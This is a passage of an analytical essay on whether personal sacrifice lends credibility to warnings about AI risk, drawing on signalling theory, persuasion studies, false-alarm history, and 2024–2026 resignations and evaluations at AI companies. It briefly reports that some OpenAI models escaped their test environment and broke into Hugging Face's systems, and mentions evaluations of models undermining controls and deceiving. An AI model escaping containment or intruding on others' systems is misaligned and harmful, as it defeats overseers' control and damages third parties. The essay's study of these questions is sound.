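OpenAI followed in November, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but argued that the terms fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. He also thought Goodfire's role resembled contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

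The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

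Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, lasting six weeks from early December, to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but has agreed not to publish any results about such models. Apollo considers these internal models a reason to embed evaluators. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public will have to rely on that committee to act on any danger in a model that OpenAI has not released.

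## Does personal sacrifice persuade?

Outside evaluators get access to an AI company only if they accept its limits on what they publish. Employees see more and are usually allowed to say less, but they can resign and speak out, giving up a salary and future shares. Spence's model implies that such a sacrifice shows that a warner is sincere but is weak evidence that the warner is right. Real audiences may reason differently. Psychologists have studied how people respond to speakers who follow their own advice or argue against their own interest, but they tested laypeople, not sceptical experts.

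### Solar panels in Connecticut

Researchers who study how beliefs spread use the term "credibility-enhancing displays" for acts that only someone who believes a claim would perform, such as eating a wild mushroom after saying it is safe. Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues tested them in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018), using a campaign for home solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns. Each town had a volunteer "solar ambassador" who encouraged other residents to join a group purchase. Ambassadors who installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more residents than those who did not.

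Ambassadors who installed panels might have had an advantage only because they were keener and campaigned harder. To check this, the team looked at whether each ambassador's roof was suitable for panels, which affects whether the owner can install them but should not affect how hard the owner campaigns. The advantage remained in this analysis.

The team also ran three randomised experiments with 1,805 people online. In the first, according to a near-final draft of the paper, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to install panels. The average was 5.06 if the ambassador had installed them and 3.97 if not, a difference of three-quarters of a standard deviation. In the third, which covered four less common habits such as buying only second-hand goods, the effect was about a third of a standard deviation.

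In the second experiment, participants read that they had accidentally overheard the ambassador talking in confidence. An ambassador who had no panels but privately praised them scored 4.89, while one who had installed panels but privately doubted them scored 2.46. The panels therefore mattered mainly as evidence of what the ambassador believed, so a warner whose sincerity nobody doubts should gain little from a sacrifice.

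An ambassador with panels has also tried the product. If the person who ate the mushroom is well the next day, everyone has some evidence that it is safe to eat. A resignation does not test the warning in this way, because nothing that happens to the former employee shows whether AI is dangerous.

### The climate researcher's house

Shahzeen Attari of Indiana University and two colleagues asked whether people discount advice from someone who ignores it. The university's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) describes two surveys in which about 3,000 Americans read about a climate researcher giving a talk on saving energy. In some versions the researcher admitted having a large house with high energy bills, and in others the house was modest and efficient.

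Attari, Krantz and Weber repeated the test with 3,646 people in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019). On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher's credibility averaged 0.51 with the modest house and 0.07 with the large one, compared with 0.55 and 0.00 in the earlier surveys. Support for the policy the researcher recommended changed much less. It changed by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the six policies, and the change for the sixth was too small to be sure of.

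The effect on credibility is large partly because two of the scale's six items measured whether the researcher's behaviour matched the advice and whether the advocacy was sincere. Everyone in the 2019 comparison learned about the house, so the result could reflect a reward for restraint, a penalty for hypocrisy, or both. In a further experiment with 1,772 people, however, a researcher who had cut back on flying or home energy use regained the credibility lost through hypocrisy.

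A researcher's home energy use has no bearing on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet, but it affected how much people trusted the researcher. People also misjudged the size of the sacrifice. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, a later article by the same researchers, notes that participants minded wasteful homes more than frequent flights, although flying accounts for much more of a researcher's carbon footprint. Attari said in 2016 that nobody yet knew whether the effects last or whether lawmakers respond the same way.

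### A criminal who wants stricter courts

Speakers can also gain trust by arguing for something that would hurt them. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had people read an interview in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued for giving the courts more power or less. The criminal was unconvincing when he argued for weaker courts, but at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly cites the study as evidence that people trust speakers who have nothing to gain. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) lists some later experiments that failed to find the effect.

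Wood also describes an experiment she ran with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken that separated sincerity from accuracy. Participants read a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor who wanted strict controls on the town's main employer, which was polluting a river. Participants who learned that he had worked with environmental groups thought he was sincere but had a one-sided view of the facts. The speech persuaded them less than it persuaded participants who were told he had a background in industry. In another version, participants learned that he was speaking to environmentalists, and they doubted that he meant what he said.

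So laypeople can believe a speaker is honest and still discount the message, if they know enough about the speaker's background. Many people who warn about AI are like the environmental lawyer, because they entered the field out of concern about AI. Giving up a salary would confirm their sincerity, but it wouldn't change the background that leads people to discount their warnings. A warning from someone who has spent years making AI more powerful should be more persuasive, regardless of what that person gave up to make it.

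### Kokotajlo's shares

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts had helped him get a job at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

Kelsey Piper of *Vox* reported the terms in May, then published company documents that contained them, some signed by senior executives. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take any former employee's shares, and Kokotajlo kept his.

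This is the clearest case of a sacrifice leading to a change at an AI company, and the change was to an employment contract. Kokotajlo's refusal left him free to describe the terms, and anyone could check his description against the documents. Altman could see that the clause looked bad without accepting any claim about superintelligence. The following month, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. In 2025, California passed a law that protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The letter probably helped draw attention to the issue, but the law had several other origins.

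Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $1.7 million is about as strong as evidence of sincerity gets, but it is weak evidence that he was right about AI. A sceptic would learn more from how accurate his forecasts have been.

### Fasting outside the office

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop the race to build more powerful AI. The London strikers asked only that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies also stopped. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week for medical reasons, Sheremet after just over two weeks and Reichstadter after about a month. Neither company agreed to the demands.

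The hunger strikers achieved less than Kokotajlo, although they risked their health and he risked only money. Hunger is equally painful whether or not AI is dangerous, so enduring it doesn't show that it is. The strikers did not work at the companies, so they had no hidden documents to reveal, and sceptics had no reason to credit them with inside knowledge. The fasts also can't have done much to change the companies' view of the strikers' sincerity, since few people questioned it.

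A very large sacrifice may even count against the warner's judgement. Suppose that, among people who fear AI, one careful person in 10,000 would go on hunger strike, and one fanatic in 100. A sceptic would then have good reason to suspect that a hunger striker is a fanatic, unless fanatics are extremely rare. Fanatics can be right, but they would probably have held their belief whatever the evidence.

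### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported two days later that 100 million people had seen his posts. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, reported that his first post had 169 million views by 13 September.

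Coxon resembled the lawyer from industry more than most people who warn about AI, because his work made models more capable. The resemblance is imperfect because he was already worried when he joined Anthropic. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab* that Coxon had moved there from OpenAI earlier that year because he expected it to be safer. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already". This prediction has a date, but because he said "could", he will not be wrong if nothing happens.

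The size of Coxon's sacrifice can't explain the size of the response. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken second place to products. Leike was more senior than Coxon and knew more about safety, yet paddo calculates that Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views. Leike gave up less, since he joined Anthropic later that month. But Geoffrey Hinton also gave up little when he left Google at 75 to speak freely, and his departure made news around the world. Coxon lacked the fame Hinton already had, but he probably benefited because many more people were ready to listen by 2026.

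A single resignation is also weak evidence because a large company would probably have one even if there were no danger. Suppose an AI company has 2,000 researchers, and each year one in 1,000 would become alarmed enough to quit with a public warning when there is no danger. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year is 86%. If real danger would raise the rate to five in 1,000, the chance would be almost 100%, so at least one resignation is only about 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real. Ten resignations in a year would be far stronger evidence, as long as the first did not inspire the rest.

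### What his colleagues said

The most informative response came from people who had not resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10% and said the company was "trying its best". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter noted that this was a personal estimate and that Hubinger thought current models were low-risk.

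Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes an essay that Amodei published a few days after the resignation. In it, he called for AI companies and countries to cooperate in pacing frontier AI development, and for more outside observers. He also wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in six to 12 months. Anthropic continued to build more powerful models.

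The timing and the fact that Hubinger and Amodei answered Coxon by name leave little doubt that he prompted their statements. He probably didn't change what either of them believed, since both had worried about AI for years and his seven-post thread contained little they didn't know. But his resignation led them to say publicly what they thought, and this gave outsiders better evidence than the resignation itself. Hubinger, for example, had access to Anthropic's research and a financial reason to be reassuring. A sceptic could still object that, like the environmental lawyer, he had chosen his career because he was worried.

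By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson was complaining about decision-making he had seen for himself, so his departure is better evidence about OpenAI's culture than Coxon's is about extinction. Outsiders would still need documents or other witnesses to confirm his account.

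### Polls and the president

The effect on the public is harder to measure. Franzen cites a survey by Blue Rose Research, a firm aligned with the Democratic Party, in which 64% of about 2,300 respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg journalist, said a year's worth of change in attitudes had happened in one week. Critics had already accused Blue Rose of asking leading questions about AI.

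A bigger problem is that the chart is from 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned and before Amodei's essay. If the survey also ended then, most of the week that Weisenthal described came before the resignation. Other events could have caused the shift. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for help in slowing automated research. OpenAI also published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the day that Coxon resigned. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credits the resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety. That is plausible, but the issue might have drawn attention that month anyway.

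President Trump was not persuaded at first. On 14 September, six days after the resignation, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press). On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, October 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters). Two weeks later Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

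Coxon's story was already widely known when Trump made the "hoax" remark, which is hard to explain if the sacrifice had convinced him. Amodei had also published his warning about the internet by then. In the 20 days between the remark and the task force, public concern kept growing and the midterm elections drew nearer. Trump may have responded to any of these, or to the prospect of China building superintelligence first. His choice of an intelligence chief to lead the task force suggests he saw AI at least partly as a national security issue. The resignation may have helped start the events that led to the task force, but the order of events doesn't establish that Trump would have acted differently without it.

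Personal sacrifice may not persuade a sceptic who objects to the argument itself. Franzen, a technology journalist, argues that an AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could fight back with other AIs. Both claims can be challenged, but Coxon's sincerity has no bearing on whether they are true. A sceptic who holds them needs counterarguments, which resignation letters rarely contain.

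### Should worried employees leave?

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Several reasons support his view. Leading AI companies depend on a small number of skilled researchers, so departures might slow them down. People who leave no longer need their employer's approval to speak, although they still have to keep its secrets. And as long as respected safety researchers work at a company, politicians and recruits may assume that it is run responsibly.

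However, a company can replace someone who leaves, perhaps with someone less worried. Employees can examine models that nobody outside has seen, argue against a release and build safeguards. Former employees lose that access, and what they know soon goes out of date. Because Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, he could say with authority in September 2026 that the company had no plan.

Whether resigning helps depends largely on the job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by leaving he stopped contributing to what he feared, as the biologists of 1974 did when they halted their own experiments. But the biologists had persuaded everyone else in the field to stop too, while Anthropic's other researchers carried on. Someone who works on safeguards faces a harder choice, because if they leave, the company may continue at the same pace with weaker safeguards. It also matters whether the company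 listens. Coxon moved to the company he thought more careful, but within months he decided that neither was acting responsibly. His experience gives some support to Bengio's view, but it is one person's judgement.

Staying also makes an employee's warning less credible. An employee who says that AI may kill everyone but keeps building it looks like the climate researcher with the large house, and many people conclude that the employee can't really believe the warning. Attari's results suggest that such a person would become more credible by leaving, as the researcher did by cutting back. But staying doesn't reliably indicate disbelief. Hubinger and Coxon both thought the danger was serious, and one stayed while the other left. Resigning shows that a person thinks staying is not worth it, which depends on the person's influence and prospects as well as on the danger.

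If many worried employees follow Bengio's advice, outsiders will also find it harder to interpret what the remaining staff say. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would object to a risky release. If 25 of the 30 resign, the share of the company's researchers who are content with the release rises from 70% to 93%, although the model is no safer. Anyone who later hears that nearly all the company's experts support a release would need to know how many had left and why.

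## What happens when a warning proves false or serves the warner?

Employees who resign in public have decided that speaking out is worth the sacrifice. Others with the same fears say nothing because they may look foolish or be blamed for wasted money if the catastrophe never happens. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) examined this reluctance in ten studies with 5,342 participants.

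### Who stays silent

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risks who saw a 5% chance that a new virus would emerge within three years and kill millions. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if the public would learn their names and 5.25 if it would not.

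People feared blame most when the harm was unlikely. Each person in another group imagined either a storm that was 99% likely and would kill a million people or one that was 1% likely and would kill 100 million, so the expected number of deaths was almost the same. Those who imagined the unlikely storm were more willing to pay a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. In the same way, 500 AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely AI catastrophe than of a likely but smaller harm. Participants were also more reluctant to warn when nobody else had done so and when there was no objective evidence. The first person to warn of an unprecedented risk often faces all of these conditions at once.

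Their fear seems justified, since even judges and lawyers thought a warning less justifiable if the harm had not occurred. The cases were hypothetical, but people who report real dangers describe the same pressure. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, 42.9% of the field epidemiologists surveyed said fear of punishment or blame strongly affects whether people report outbreaks.

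In the example based on Spence's model, only people who were more than 40% sure would speak. An expert who thinks a harm 5% likely would expect to lose 11.5 for a gain of 8 and would stay silent, even if 5% is the correct figure and the harm is large enough to deserve attention. Sceptics would then hear mainly from people who are very confident or don't care about their reputations, and might conclude that everyone who worries about the technology is an extremist.

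Each public warning also makes it safer for the next person to give one. So when warnings suddenly increase, a sceptic can't easily tell whether new evidence has appeared or people have become less afraid to speak.

Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts warn anonymously through an institution that publishes their estimates, arguments and qualifications. This would encourage experts to warn of risks they put at 5%, but it would also remove the penalty for exaggerating. The institution could discourage exaggeration by giving each expert a permanent pseudonym and scoring their forecasts over time.

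### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Weather forecasters have the best data on this question, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%.

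Casualty figures don't show whether people ignored the warnings, so other researchers asked residents what they had done. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that a county's actual rate of false alarms predicted whether residents took protective action but did not predict how many false alarms they thought there had been. This is puzzling if false alarms reduce protective action by making people consciously distrust forecasters. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the actual rate did not predict protective action at all. Most earlier research on hurricanes and floods had found no effect either.

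Tornado forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they then miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Missed disasters can also destroy trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that reviewers later judged an evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière in 1976–77 justified, although no eruption followed. It contrasts this with the lasting criticism of failures to warn before eruptions at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019.

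This evidence supports some concern about false alarms, but it is a poor guide to warnings about AI or pandemics. People in a tornado-prone county hear many separate warnings and soon learn how each turned out.

### The pandemic that never came

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of swine flu, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and experts believed that every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole population before the next winter. In March, experts called together by President Ford unanimously supported the plan, and Congress later provided $135 million.

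Hansen and Tickner describe what happened next in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. About 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and six of those patients had died. The disorder affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. The government suspended the programme, and the pandemic never came. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation. Sencer lost his job in 1977.

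The warning itself was reasonable, even for someone who thought a pandemic unlikely. The 1957 pandemic had cost the United States $7 billion and the 1968 pandemic $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, spending $135 million on it would be worthwhile when the chance of a pandemic was above about 4% using the 1957 figure, or 7% using the 1968 one. Side effects would raise these thresholds.

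The decision to vaccinate people before the virus reappeared is harder to defend. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. According to some accounts, Sencer and a few others considered this during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long, but the full committee never properly discussed it. British researchers had given six volunteers the virus, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. A stockpile would still have cost much of the money, but would have avoided the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

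### Was Y2K a false alarm?

No swine flu pandemic came, and vaccination can't explain its absence because most Americans were never vaccinated. The Y2K warning is harder to judge because programmers did most of the repairs before the deadline. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year and would confuse 2000 with 1900. By common estimates, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

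People who call Y2K a false alarm point out that some countries, including Italy and Russia, did much less to prepare and also had few serious failures. Others reply that such countries often relied less on computers or used software already repaired elsewhere.

The Year 2000 fault was real, and anyone could confirm it by setting a computer's clock forward and watching a vulnerable program fail. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, an unrepaired program miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome screening results. There was much less evidence for the popular predictions that planes would crash and power grids collapse. By the end of 1999, many governments no longer expected a disaster, so the quiet new year was what the best-informed people had forecast. The quiet doesn't show how much damage the fault would have caused without the repairs.

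### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Richard Clarke's research started from disasters and found the experts whom officials had ignored. Hansen and Tickner examined the opposite complaint, that governments overreact to imaginary dangers. They collected 88 alleged examples, most of them from a few critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if it had led to government action and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

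| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Governments never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precautions could create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | The 1976 swine flu campaign |

The other three false alarms concerned saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare, but their list can't show what proportion of warnings are false because it collects warnings that critics called false alarms, not a sample of all warnings. It does show that critics often use the label wrongly, since it includes ozone depletion and global warming. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and led some parents to refuse the vaccine,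 but it doesn't count as a false alarm by Hansen and Tickner's definition because health agencies never restricted the vaccine.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objected that an earlier version of the review had classified highly uncertain risks as real. For example, it had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Even by their own verdicts, four of the 32 cases they classed as either real or false were false alarms, or one in eight. If all 11 warnings that governments never acted on were also false, the share would rise to about a third.

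A different selection of cases gives a higher figure. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied 31 public controversies about health risks from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 warnings valid and 13 mistaken. An earlier researcher had chosen the cases because they were controversial, which makes them a fairer sample than a list of alleged mistakes. Warnings from scientists at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that sources or journalists had hyped were no more or less likely to be true than others.

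### What a quiet outcome proves

A warner who gives a harm a 5% chance expects it not to happen 19 times out of 20. The absence of accidents with recombinant DNA was therefore weak evidence against the scientists who had thought harm unlikely but worth guarding against. If someone warns of ten unrelated harms, each with a 5% chance, there is still a 60% chance that none of them will occur.

Repeated quiet outcomes do count against the warner. Ten of them favour a sceptic who thought all these dangers negligible over the warner by about 1.7 to 1, and it takes 45 to reach 10 to 1. A warner who had given a 90% chance would fall that far behind after a single quiet outcome. Listeners need to know what probability the warner gave. Otherwise, they may blame a careful warner for an outcome the warner expected, or let an alarmist excuse any number of failures by saying the risk was always small.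 worldspiritsockpuppet, in *How much should the ideal person*, recommends keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them.

Stating a probability may also help the warner. Research by Jared LeClerc and a colleague, reported in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), found that people are more likely to trust and follow a weather warning that includes a probability. Caviola and colleagues found that people blamed a mistaken warner less if the warner had said how unlikely the harm was.

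### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

Honest warners may lose their reputations if nothing happens, but a company that warns about its own product may gain publicity in the meantime. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI called this "an experiment" and said it was not sure the decision was right, according to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*.

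According to CSET, many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was deliberately creating hype, while people who worked on AI policy mostly approved. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) pointed out that OpenAI had given journalists access to the model and asked them to write about it.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. By then, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, so withholding the model could delay misuse only briefly. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

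OpenAI had no commercial product to hold back in 2019, so delaying GPT-2's full release cost it little revenue, and the publicity was valuable. The delay was therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. But OpenAI had admitted its uncertainty and relaxed the restriction as evidence accumulated, so it is hard to call the episode a false prediction of disaster.

### Did Anthropic pay for its warning?

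Anthropic had much more revenue at stake on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. It gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, through Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

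Others suspected that the warnings were marketing. Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, quoted another writer's complaint that AI companies had previously called their products too dangerous to release. Sam Altman, whose own company had withheld GPT-2, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argued that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them.

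The podcaster Rob Wiblin replied that Anthropic was making a real sacrifice, because the model could raise its annual revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype* objects that Wiblin gave no source for this figure. It suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to build excitement about an unfinished model before selling shares to the public.

Lost revenue can't settle this dispute, because a company gives up a lot of money only if its model is as good as it says. Citing the lost billions as evidence therefore assumes that Anthropic was telling the truth about the model. If the model is mediocre or unfinished, withholding it costs very little, so a bluff is cheaper than an honest warning, which is the opposite of what Spence's signaling model requires.

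Anthropic's claims were more credible because outsiders could check them. Some Glasswing members competed with Anthropic, and the people who maintain a piece of software can confirm whether a reported flaw exists. Customers could soon judge a related model too. According to mythos.one, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but passed high-risk requests to another model. The public release risked embarrassing Anthropic if it had exaggerated, though it also limited how much revenue the company gave up.

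The warning could be marketing and still be true. An AI that can break into software is dangerous because it is capable, so the same facts will alarm governments and attract customers. But proof that an AI can find software flaws would not establish that it could cause human extinction, which is far harder.

### Campaigners and sceptics have interests too

Businesses that spread fear usually direct it at a competitor's products. In the 1880s, Thomas Edison promoted his direct current as safe and campaigned against the alternating current sold by his rival George Westinghouse. An AI company that warns about its own products takes a larger commercial risk, but it can still benefit if governments respond with rules smaller competitors can't afford to follow. DuPont, too, eventually had commercial reasons to support limits on CFCs.

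Groups that campaign on AI risk also depend on donors who believe in the danger, such as Jaan Tallinn. A group that announced there was nothing to fear would probably lose its income and its purpose. Another warning from the group is therefore weak evidence, because it would probably have issued one whether or not the danger was real. Publications that don't help the group's cause are more informative, such as Grace's unflattering comparison between AI and recombinant DNA, which MIRI published. The money doesn't show that campaigners are insincere, since donors look for people who are already worried.

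Sceptics can have as much at stake as warners. Hansen and Tickner report that some regulated companies have recruited scientists and media experts to deny risks, real or not. *Big Bang, Low Bar* advises decision makers to expect attacks on warners' motives from people whose interests the warning threatens.

In *The death of humanity* (October 2026), Messer wrote that people who predict an AI catastrophe have "something to sell". Messer co-founded a company that sells AI software, so the same suspicion applies to him. He also argued that the warners switched from predicting mass unemployment to predicting extinction in late 2023, after the first prediction had failed. But the Singularity Institute had been warning about extinction for more than a decade by then, and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement about it that May. Messer's employment figures are better evidence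 because anyone can check them, but they bear on whether AI is destroying jobs, not on whether people could lose control of it.
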